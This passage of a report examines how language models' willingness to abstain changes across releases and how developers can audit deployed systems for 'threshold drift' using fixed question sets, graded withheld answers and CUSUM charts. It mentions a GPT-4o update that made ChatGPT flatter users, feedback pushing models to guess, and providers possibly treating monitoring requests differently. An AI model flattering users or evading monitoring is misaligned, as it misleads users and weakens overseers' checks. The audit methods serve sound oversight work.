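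| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | at most 39% | at most 39% | at least 22% | at most 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% | at most 60% |

The GPT-5 figures are from Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, and the GPT-5.5 figures are launch results reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra ran at "high" reasoning effort. The range for GPT-5.1 follows from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launch article, in which only three models had a net score above zero and GPT-5.1 ranked second.

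OpenAI's rate fell by at least 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, rose by more than 20 points by GPT-5.5, and then fell by at least 26 points by GPT-6 Astra. These changes are far too large to be noise, because with thousands of questions the sampling error on each rate is only about one point. They also don't form a steady decline in abstention. The table leaves out intermediate versions such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the later changes could have taken more than one release.

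Google's models moved towards more caution. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times the 26% rate of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, so above 78%. The Decoder reported a rate of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The newest Google models were tested on a revised version of the test, so their results need a separate comparison. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model tested, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstained or was partly right on the remaining 37%.

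Argon's extremely low rate came with fewer right answers. Its net score was no higher than 46, so it got at most 48% of the questions right and failed to give a full answer to about half or more. Argon could score higher than Carbon only if each wrong answer lost more than about four points, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 80%. For the patient's question, where a wrong "yes" scored −9, Argon could be the better choice.

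### Changes in the test itself

Results in a series like this can also change because the test was revised. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected unclear ones and added new ones. The revised version has 3,000 questions, and the methodology warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier version.

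Claude Fable 5.1's scores on both versions give a rough idea of how much the change matters. At maximum effort, it got 67% right on the old version with a net score of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. On the new version, it got 68% right with a net score of 46, which implies a rate of about 69%. Rounding alone could account for that difference. If the change affected other models similarly, the new questions can't explain most of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 50% and Argon's 4%. But one model is weak evidence for that, because the new questions could affect other companies' models differently.

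The grader also changed, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Graders can disagree on replies that mix doubt with a guess. In one example from the original instructions, a model says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them correct. The instructions classify this reply as "not attempted", but a different grader might classify it as an answer.

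Artificial Analysis (2026) found that after the August update most models moved by less than one point on its overall Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The hallucination rate could still have changed substantially, because it made up only 4% of the index at the time, so a ten-point change in the rate would have moved the index by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.5's launch result came before the update and GPT-6 Astra's September result came after it, so some of the difference between them could come from the grader.

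### What a hallucination rate says about the threshold

The hallucination rate can rise even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models answer only when they are more than 50% confident. The first is 90% confident on 20 of 100 questions and 10% confident on the rest. It gets 18 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 80. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 2/82, or 2%. The second model knows more and is 90% confident on 80 questions. It gets 72 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 20, for a rate of 8/28, or 29%. Its rate is much higher because it answers more questions, which produces more wrong answers and fewer abstentions.

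Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the original questions right and had a hallucination rate of 48%. The hallucination rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, but 73% for Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to a different line of models. Fable 5.1 looks far less cautious than Claude 4.1 Opus by that measure, but it gave wrong answers to fewer questions (24% of the total, compared with 31%) and had a lower selective risk (26%, compared with 46%). These figures aren't enough to tell whether Fable 5.1 answers at a lower probability of being right or simply knows much more.

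The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, but selective risk fell from 56% to 39%. The combined share of abstentions and partly right replies fell from 12% to 6%, which could reflect greater knowledge, a lower threshold for answering, or both. Liu and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 suggests that both may have contributed.

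The falls are easier to interpret. GPT-5.1 was no more accurate than GPT-5, so greater knowledge can't explain why it declined to answer at least 22% of the questions instead of 12%. GPT-6 Astra declined more often than GPT-5.5, even though it probably had more knowledge. In both cases, the newer model had either become more cautious or learned to recognize more of its likely errors, which would be an improvement without any change in the threshold.

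### Movement in both directions

A model's willingness to answer can change sharply in three months under the same product name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same opinion-survey questions. The share that GPT-4 answered fell from about 98% to 22%, while GPT-3.5 answered slightly more than before. This was not abstention for lack of knowledge, since a model that declines to give an opinion may be following a rule against taking sides.

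Models have moved both towards answering and towards declining, often by large amounts, so the public record doesn't look like the ten-release example. Google's rate fell sharply and OpenAI's fell twice, although users' dislike of "I don't know" might be expected to push every company the same way. If feedback was pushing these models to answer more, something else outweighed it at least some of the time.

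The benchmark figures alone aren't enough to identify what changed in GPT-5.1. It may have had a larger training penalty for errors, different examples of good replies or a more accurate estimate of its own knowledge, and each would affect the scores in a similar way. The figures also aren't enough to determine how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to any of the models. OpenAI used such data in the GPT-4o update alongside several other changes, so even the company could give only an early assessment of which changes had mattered.

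This evidence is also poorly suited to finding gradual drift. Benchmark tables mostly compare named models, which can differ in size, training data and reasoning effort as well as in how they learned from feedback. Developers can also update a model without renaming it, as with the five major updates to GPT-4o. If a threshold slipped by two points with each update and then jumped when the next named model replaced it, the table would show only the jump. Artificial Analysis also tests models with a prompt that encourages them to admit ignorance, so its results may not match how models behave in products with different instructions.

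The record is evidence against the idea that feedback steadily reduces abstention across the industry. It provides much less evidence about a product that keeps one underlying model and retrains it on user ratings every week, where each version starts from the last and nothing interrupts the constant pressure against abstaining. The arithmetic of the ten releases is most worrying for such a product, and usually only the developer has the data to check it.

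## Auditing a deployed system for threshold drift

A developer can audit a system for threshold drift with a fixed set of questions, a working copy of an old release and a few hundred graded answers. The audit has five steps: testing every release on the same questions, finding out why abstention changed, estimating the threshold in use, grading both live answers and those the system withheld, and charting the results each week.

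### One question set for every release

The set needs three kinds of question. Easy questions, which every release should get right, reveal needless abstention. Obscure questions matter most, because the system's confidence in its answers to them is most likely to be near the threshold. Unanswerable questions, such as one about the side effects of an invented drug, test whether a release still declines when no right answer exists. A set of 1,000 might have 600 obscure questions, 200 easy ones and 200 unanswerable ones. The developer should report the three groups separately, so that a steady abstention rate on easy questions doesn't hide a fall on the others.

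The developer runs each new release on the whole set and compares its answers with those of both the previous release and the reference release. To run the reference release on new questions later, the developer needs to keep its weights, prompt and software in working order, not just its old scores. Google's long-term ad experiments similarly needed users who had stayed on the old setting.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring how often two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person. This reveals changes that cancel out in the abstention rate. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 questions, a new release answers 60 that the old one declined and declines 60 that the old one answered. The abstention rate stays the same, but 12% of the outcomes have changed. The change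 may be an improvement, and the developer can read those 120 questions to check. The measure misses answers that go from right to wrong, so someone has to grade the answers too. It also helps to compare each new version with the reference release, since consecutive versions may differ very little.

Testing each release on the same questions makes small changes much easier to detect. In the ten-release example, a fall of two percentage points was only 0.9 standard errors when each version had its own sample of 1,000 questions. Suppose both versions get the same 1,000 questions, and the new one answers 30 that the old one declined and declines 10 that the old one answered. The same two-point fall is now about 3.2 standard errors, because the 960 questions with unchanged outcomes add no noise. Replies can also vary between runs of the same release, so the developer should run each release several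 times to see how many outcomes change by chance.

### Why abstention fell from 30% to 22%

Suppose an external rule makes an assistant abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. The reference release was well calibrated, had a threshold of 75%, and abstained on 30% of users' questions. The assistant now abstains on 22%. The questions may have become easier, the assistant may know more, its confidence may be inflated, or its threshold may be lower. An auditor can separate these causes with a random sample of 5,000 current questions.

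The auditor first runs the reference release on the current questions. The release abstains on 28% of them, so easier questions account for two points of the eight-point drop in the abstention rate.

Next, the auditor runs the current release on the same questions without letting it abstain, and records its confidence in each answer. The auditor then grades a few hundred of those answers to re-estimate the probability that an answer is right at each confidence level. By these new estimates, 25% of the answers fall below the old threshold. The drop from 28% to 25% therefore comes from greater knowledge, or from confidence scores that better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

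The auditor then applies the same 75% threshold to the confidence scores that the deployed rule uses, which rely on the old conversion. Only 23% of the scores fall below it, so inflated confidence accounts for another two points. The deployed system abstains on 22%, and the last point comes from the rule's lower threshold.

| Release and rule | Questions | Abstention | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
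| Reference release as deployed | Old | 30% | |
| Reference release as deployed | Current | 28% | Easier questions |
| Current release, 75% on fresh probabilities | Current | 25% | More knowledge |
| Current release, 75% on its usual scores | Current | 23% | Inflated confidence |
| Current release as deployed | Current | 22% | Lower threshold |

Five of the eight points are harmless, and the other three are erosion unless someone chose to lower the threshold. Those three points correspond to 150 questions in the sample, and the auditor can check the diagnosis by grading the system's answers to them. If 90 are right, the system is now giving answers it would once have withheld, with a 60% chance of being right.

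The split depends somewhat on the order of the comparisons. For example, the gain in knowledge could look larger on the old questions than on the current ones. An auditor who still has the old questions can repeat the calculation in a different order and report a range.

Separating inflated confidence from a lower threshold is harder when the threshold is in the trained weights. Kumaran and colleagues found that a single intervention can affect both. They identified a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that distinguished high confidence from low, and added or subtracted it while the model decided whether to answer. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About 67% of the total effect came through the model's confidence and 26% through how it turned confidence into a decision. Training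 on feedback could plausibly change both too. Either change lets through answers that are too likely to be wrong, but the remedy for inflated confidence is recalibration, while the remedy for a changed decision rule is a different reward or prompt.

### Estimating the threshold in use

The threshold in use is the calibrated confidence at which the system answers half the time. To estimate it, the auditor asks each question twice. One run measures confidence without giving the system an option to abstain, because offering that option can change its confidence. The other run uses normal conditions and records whether the system abstains. The auditor also needs a separate set of graded questions to convert confidence into the probability of a correct answer, and needs to redo this conversion for each release. Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's threshold at 77%, using 1,000 questions for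 the conversion and another 1,000 for the estimate.

They fitted a smooth curve, but grouping the questions by confidence is simpler. The table gives invented results for two releases.

| Calibrated confidence | Reference release abstains | Current release abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 96% | 90% |
| 50–60% | 90% | 74% |
| 60–70% | 72% | 46% |
| 70–80% | 50% | 25% |
| 80–90% | 20% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 4% | 2% |

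The reference release abstains half the time in the 70–80% group, so its threshold is about 75%. The current release's abstention rate crosses 50% between the midpoints of the 50–60% and 60–70% groups, and linear interpolation puts its threshold at about 64%. By Chow's rule, the system used to treat an error as three times as bad as a right answer was good, and now treats it as 1.8 times as bad. With 100 questions in each group, the sampling error on each threshold is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point fall.

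This method works only for systems that abstain reasonably often. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. If a system answers more than half the time even at its lowest confidence, the auditor can report only that the threshold is below the range tested.

### When confidence saturates

An external rule can stop working even though its threshold stays the same. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) showed this with a small neural network that sorts internet traffic into normal activity and types of attack. The network abstained when its highest probability was below 50%. Santillana left one type of attack out of training and then tested the network on that type. The network should have abstained, because none of its labels was correct.

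On one collection of traffic, the network abstained on between 3% and 92% of the unfamiliar attacks, depending on their type, with an average of 37.5%. On another, it almost never abstained at the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 99% increased the average to 97.3% on the first collection but only to 17.8% on the second. The increase was smaller on the second because the network's median confidence was at least 99.9% for five of the seven types of attack, and it mostly misclassified the attacks as normal traffic.

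Calibration also worsened over time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points on traffic similar to the training data, but about 40 points on traffic from later days. Santillana concludes that a saturated model needs recalibration on current data, and that a stricter threshold won't fix it.

Even retraining on new data may not increase abstention. When Santillana retrained the network with some examples of the missing attacks, marked as unfamiliar, average abstention on those attacks rose from 37.5% to 87.9% in the first collection. In the second, it stayed at zero, although the network's separate attack detector improved.

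An external rule that withholds low-confidence answers depends on the scores it receives, whether the system is a chatbot or a traffic classifier. If training pushes almost all of an assistant's scores above 95%, a rule that withholds answers scoring below 75% will withhold almost nothing, and a review of the settings would find no change. The auditor should plot the confidence scores for every release and record how many answers the rule withholds.

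Extreme confidence scores can still be useful if they usually rank right answers above wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues could correct GPT-4o's scores because a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 90% of the time. If right and wrong answers both score 99.9%, the developer needs another way to measure confidence.

### Grading live answers and withheld ones

A fixed question set gradually becomes less like what people ask, so the auditor also needs to grade a random sample of live replies. The sample should include withheld answers, recovered offline as for the abstention log, because the auditor can find errors in the visible answers but needs the withheld ones to find needless abstentions.

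Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 questions in a month and abstains on 2,200 of them. Experts grade 400 of its 7,800 answers and find 48 wrong, a selective risk of 12%. They also grade 400 withheld answers and find 220 right, or 55%. At these rates, the assistant gave about 940 wrong answers and withheld about 1,210 right ones. With a threshold of 75%, the abstentions look justified on the whole, since only 55% of the withheld answers were right.

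The assistant is too cautious about software and not cautious enough about drug interactions. Of the withheld answers, 80 were about software, and 68 of those (85%) were right. Of the answers that users saw, 60 were about drug interactions, and only 36 of those (60%) were right. Moving one threshold for the whole product would make one of these problems worse, but better confidence estimates for each topic could help with both.

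Recovering the withheld answers gives an auditor information that outside evaluators often can't get. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data and estimates how well a system would have done if it had not been allowed to abstain. This estimate is possible if abstention is partly random and the test questions are independent of the training data. If the system always abstains on the same questions, its visible answers aren't enough, because the withheld ones could be arbitrarily bad.

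A forced answer may differ from the one the system would have given if it had chosen to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o an option to abstain, the answer it had chosen without that option was still its highest-rated answer, apart from abstaining, in 82% of cases. The auditor can draw several offline answers to each question to see how much they vary.

Expert grading is expensive, but a language model acting as judge can supplement it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with a model's judgments. In one test, questions that a small model couldn't answer began arriving at step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, more than 200 steps after the error rate passed the limit. With human labels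 alone, the alarm came at about step 530.

### Adding up small falls

A single week's result may be too noisy to reveal a small fall in abstention. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the weekly deviations, so several small falls can together trigger an alarm.

Suppose the developer sends the deployed system 500 questions each week, drawn at random from a large private collection. The reference release abstains on 30% of such questions, and its weekly results have a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which this week's rate is below 30%. The running total *C* starts at zero, and each week the developer calculates

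*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*).

The allowance *k* removes small deviations that are probably noise, and the total never goes below zero, so a cautious month can't offset a later fall. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, recommends setting *k* to half the shift one wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one standard deviation, which is two points of abstention here, *k* is 0.5. The alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a limit *h*, which is 4 in this example.

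| Week | Abstention | *z* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.4% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 31.2% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 28.6% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 27.8% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 28.8% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 27.2% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 27.6% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 27.4% | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The alarm sounds in week 10, although no single week was even two standard deviations below the baseline. The total has been nonzero since week 4, so the developer should look first at what changed around then. The average abstention rate since week 4, 27.7%, is a reasonable estimate of the new rate.

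A higher *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table gives average waiting times published by SAS, a maker of statistical software, for a chart that looks only for falls, with *k* set to 0.5.

| Change in abstention | Alarm limit 4 | Alarm limit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 335 weeks | 931 weeks |
| Falls by 1 point | 27 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Falls by 2 points | 8.4 weeks | 10.4 weeks |
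| Falls by 4 points | 3.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks |

A limit of 4 gives about one false alarm every six years, which seems acceptable for detecting a two-point fall two weeks sooner. But each additional chart adds false alarms, so twenty topics with a chart each would produce one about every 17 weeks. A developer who tests every release and releases every five hours, as Cursor can, would get one about every ten weeks from a single chart. Charting rises as well as falls roughly doubles the number of false alarms, but it also shows when a system is becoming too cautious.

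These waiting times assume a sudden, lasting change. If the abstention rate instead falls by 0.2 points a week, the alarm sounds in week 14, ignoring noise, after a total fall of 2.8 points. This works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the developer reset it every week to the latest release's rate, each new deviation would be only 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance, and the alarm would sound only by chance.

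An ordinary control chart, which sounds an alarm when one result is three standard deviations from the baseline, detects small changes much more slowly than a CUSUM. According to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the ordinary chart takes an average of 44 periods to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 10 for a CUSUM with a limit of 5. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, at 2.0 periods against 2.6, so it makes sense to use both. After fixing a problem, the developer can restart the CUSUM at half its limit instead of zero. This cuts the average time to detect a remaining shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 periods, with only slightly more frequent false alarms.

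The textbook also warns about baselines estimated from a short trial. The estimated standard deviation is too small about half the time, which makes false alarms more frequent. A developer who has a working reference release can run it on a hundred weekly samples at once and get a far better estimate.

A CUSUM chart tuned for one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitored models for deterioration during long conversations. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In some conversations, performance declined from the first turn, so the baseline period already included the decline. An audit that starts after a year of training on user feedback has the same weakness, because its reference release may already have drifted.

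In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for monitoring deployed models with this kind of alarm, but notes that their interactions are not independent. For example, a drug recall could bring thousands of nearly identical questions in one week, and the abstention rate would vary far more than the usual formula predicts. A developer who charts live abstention should therefore estimate the standard deviation from past weeks. Xie also notes that an alarm may invalidate earlier calibration guarantees, so an external rule might need new graded questions before anyone relies on its scores again.

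### Wording, graders and leaked questions

A change in wording can shift abstention much more than months of drift might. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, 2026) gave four open models difficult questions and on-topic documents that didn't contain the answers. Some conversations began with the model's own earlier wrong answer, presented as a confident statement by the assistant. In others, a user insisted that this wrong answer was right and asked the model to confirm it.

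The confident statement lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points. The insistent-user wording raised abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5 but hardly changed it for Gemma, while Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording. The insistent version changed both the speaker and the request, and declining to confirm a claim could count as abstention, so the experiment can't separate these effects. For an auditor, the size of the effect matters more than its cause, because the deployed system's abstention rate could move by tens of points without any change in the model if users start quoting the assistant's earlier answers back to it.

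The list of permitted replies also matters, as it did in Moon's tests. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, three models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time when it was added as an option to true-or-false logic questions, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" had nearly the same effect, so the models were partly responding to the extra option itself. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

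An audit should keep its wording fixed between releases and resemble the product as closely as possible. If users type open questions, a multiple-choice test may measure a different threshold. The auditor can also write three or four versions of each question, including one that appears midway through a conversation, and test every release with all of them. A fall in the measured threshold under every version is much stronger evidence of drift than a fall under one.

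Graders need clear rules about what counts as abstention. Pagadala and colleagues distinguish technical failures, statements that the model can't answer, and replies that commit to no single answer. When Qwen3.5 was given the earlier wrong answer without any documents, it abstained in 2.0% of its replies, failed in 11.0% and gave no single answer in 3.4%. Counting all of these as abstention would have given 16.4%, and fixing the technical failures would then have looked like a large loss of caution.

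Two model judges agreed on 94.4% of the labels in that study. That is good agreement, but if most of the disagreements went one way, replacing one judge with the other could shift the measured abstention rate by more than two percentage points. Anyone who has to change judges, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience, should save the old replies and regrade them with the new judge, so that the same judge grades both releases.

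Leaked test questions are harder to notice. If they enter the training data, the model will know the answers and abstain less, which looks like greater knowledge. The auditor can test for a leak by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose the reference release abstains on 30% of both the old and the new questions, while the current release abstains on 20% of the old ones and 28% of the new ones. The eight-point gap between old and new questions suggests a leak, and the real fall in abstention is closer to two points than to ten.

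### What an outsider can find out

Someone outside the company that runs a model can cheaply detect that it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. In tests on small open models, it could detect changes as small as one step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices.

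The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programs reach a model, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the companies could confirm them. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from the text of its replies alone. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the service OpenRouter supplied token probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which one appears. The researchers tested it on 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only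 methods.

Neither method can identify what changed. New hardware, a different prompt and further training can all trigger the same alarm without affecting abstention. A provider could also recognize the monitoring requests and treat them differently. The alarm is still a cheap way to decide when to run the full question set again.

With that question set, an outsider can measure coverage, selective risk and how both change between dates. If the endpoint returns probabilities, the outsider can also estimate the threshold in use. These results are for the model as reached through the endpoint and may not hold for the company's own app, which may use a different prompt or an external rule. An outsider can't sample real users' questions or find out why the threshold moved.

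| Question | With query access only | Internal records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed? | Usually | Release history, to confirm it |
| Does it abstain less on the same questions? | Yes | None |
| Has its threshold fallen? | Roughly, if it returns probabilities | Confidence scores, for a better estimate |
| Is it guessing more on users' questions? | No | Live questions and replies |
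| Did user feedback cause the fall? | No | Reward weights, training data and prompt history |
| Did anyone decide on it? | No | Records of release decisions |

Developers can also miss changes in their own systems, so access to internal records helps only if someone has kept them and looks at them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that worsened Claude's replies and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

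In the ten-week example, suppose the records show that in week 3 the developer doubled the weight of thumbs-up ratings in the reward and removed a sentence about uncertainty from the prompt. Either change could have caused the fall in abstention. Restoring the sentence takes minutes, so the developer should try that first and run the weekly questions again. If abstention stays near 28%, the developer can then repeat the training from the week 3 model with the old reward weight and compare the two versions. An outsider who saw the same fall would not know about either change.

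## Deciding who controls the threshold

An audit can show that a threshold has fallen, but someone needs the authority to accept or reverse the drop. That authority could go to users, the organization that deploys the assistant, the developer's product team, a separate risk owner inside the developer, or a regulator or standards body. The table compares these options for an assistant in a pharmacy chain's app.

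| Controller | Knowledge of what errors cost | Gain from more answers | Harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows her own circumstances but misses many errors | An immediate answer | Injury or loss, unless the answer affects someone else |
| Pharmacy chain | Knows its customers and what happens after an abstention | Fewer calls to staff | Complaints, lawsuits and lost customers |
| Product team | Sees ratings and usage across many customers | Better ratings and more use | Some damage to the product's reputation |
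| Risk owner | Sees graded errors and incident reports | None directly | Blame for errors that got through |
| Regulator or standards body | Learns of serious incidents at many companies, often late | None | Public criticism after a scandal |

The product team has the most data and the best tools for changing the threshold, but it should not have sole control. It usually judges its success by ratings and usage, which reflect every visible abstention but miss many errors. A risk owner, who is responsible for limiting harm and does not report to the product team, may have the opposite bias. People will blame her for a wrong answer that causes a bleed, but probably not for an abstention that leads a patient to skip their medicine. The company can correct for this by also holding her responsible for needless abstentions.

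The pharmacy chain knows what happens after the assistant abstains. If a pharmacist picks up the phone within a minute, "I don't know" does the patient little harm. But each call costs the chain money, so it also has a reason to want a lower threshold. A regulator has no such interest and can compare companies, but it can't work out a sensible threshold for every topic in every product.

### How much control users should have

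Errors harm some users more than others, which is the best argument for letting users choose the threshold. A pharmacist who checks every answer against a reference book might value an error at −1, which gives a threshold of 50%. The patient with the blood thinner values it at −9 and needs 90%. With a single threshold of 75%, the system would withhold an answer it is 70% sure of, which would be worth 0.4 points to the pharmacist, and give the patient an answer it is 80% sure of, which is worth −1 to her. Needless abstention also does harm, often for reasons only the user knows, such as her pharmacy being closed until Monday.

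Choosing a setting is also a better way for a user to express a preference than rating a reply. She chooses the setting before she sees an answer, so she has to consider that the answer might be wrong. When she rates a reply, she rewards any error she doesn't notice.

But she can't easily tell how well her setting works. Suppose she wants at least 90% of answers to be right, and at her setting only 80% are. If she notices 30% of the errors, she sees mistakes in 6% of the answers and concludes that the assistant is doing better than she asked. In Nahar and colleagues' study, people with a strong need for definite answers were the worst at noticing errors, and they may also be the people who most want to lower the threshold.

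The user may not be the person an error harms. A landlord who asks whether a gas heater is safe might count only a third of the harm to his tenants. If a wrong answer should carry a 9-point penalty, he will set the penalty at 3 points and choose a threshold of 75% instead of 90%.

Users should therefore be able to raise the threshold freely, but lower it only to a limit someone else has set.

### Pressure from competitors

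A developer that wants a high threshold may worry about losing users to a competitor whose model guesses. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied a related pressure with data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They modeled whether people make risky requests and which language model people prefer when some models may refuse, then estimated how refusal policies affect market shares.

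Proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares than open-source ones, even though they refused more often. Those refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that forcing every company to follow the same policy could concentrate the market further in favor of proprietary models.

These were safety refusals, not abstentions. The shares also come from choices on a comparison site, where nobody has to pay for a model or rely on it for months. Still, the result suggests that a company with a better model can be somewhat cautious and still compete. A shared abstention threshold might also favor the strongest models, because a model that knows more can answer more questions at the same threshold. Weaker competitors would have to abstain more often and could no longer make up for knowing less by guessing.

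Companies respond to complaints about unhelpful replies. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entry for March 3, 2026 describes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats and directly reflected user feedback. OpenAI also described the new answers as more accurate. The entry doesn't include an abstention rate, so readers can't tell whether the update removed only useless warnings or also lowered the threshold.

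### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

After the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. The promise applies even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against a release is an imperfect measurement or testers' judgment. OpenAI also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

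These commitments could catch a sudden rise in guessing, and OpenAI has acted on its monitoring before. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week because automated tools had detected more content flags. A gradual fall in abstention would be harder to catch without a reference release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports how many claims contain a factual error and how many responses contain at least one, on three sets of difficult prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. The hallucination section reports no abstention rate and sets no error rate that would stop a launch.

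A fall in errors can hide a lower threshold. Suppose the old model gave 20 wrong answers to 100 hard questions. The new model is more accurate and would give 8 at the old threshold, but its threshold has dropped, so it gives 12. The report would show 40% fewer errors, although a third of the remaining errors came from the lower threshold. One of OpenAI's three prompt sets also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, because it consists of conversations that users flagged as containing errors. The other two sets, one of which covers difficult medical, legal and financial questions, don't have this limitation.

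The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document describing the behavior the company wants, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. People in Nahar and colleagues' study gave ratings that contradict this order, preferring wrong answers to abstentions. A company with this policy that trains on such ratings is therefore working against it.

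The ranking doesn't determine a threshold, though, because under Chow's rule any threshold above 0% and below 100% fits a ranking that puts "no answer" below a right answer and above a wrong one. OpenAI adds that the assistant should be more careful when an error could do serious harm, but gives no numbers. It also treats excessive caution as a fault. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should ask for the name of the medication. Replying "I can't answer that" and guessing that the pill is ibuprofen are both violations.

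The assistant should avoid expressing its uncertainty in percentages unless someone asks for them. That makes replies easier to read, but a user who wants 90% confidence can't tell whether "I think" meets her threshold.

OpenAI gives each instruction in its Model Spec a level of authority. The instruction to express uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest level, which context alone can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts guidelines with stronger defaults such as truthfulness, which only an explicit instruction can change and which "shouldn't quietly drift". Raising the uncertainty instruction to this level would stop the tone of a conversation from weakening it.

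But these levels concern what users and deploying organizations can change, while threshold drift comes from training. OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training produces behavior that conflicts with the document. A fall in the threshold from 75% to 65% would not clearly conflict with the document, because it contains no threshold. OpenAI has revised the document twice since October 2025, most recently in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A broad group from different parts of the company approves the final changes, which brings in many kinds of expertise but doesn't make one person responsible for the threshold.

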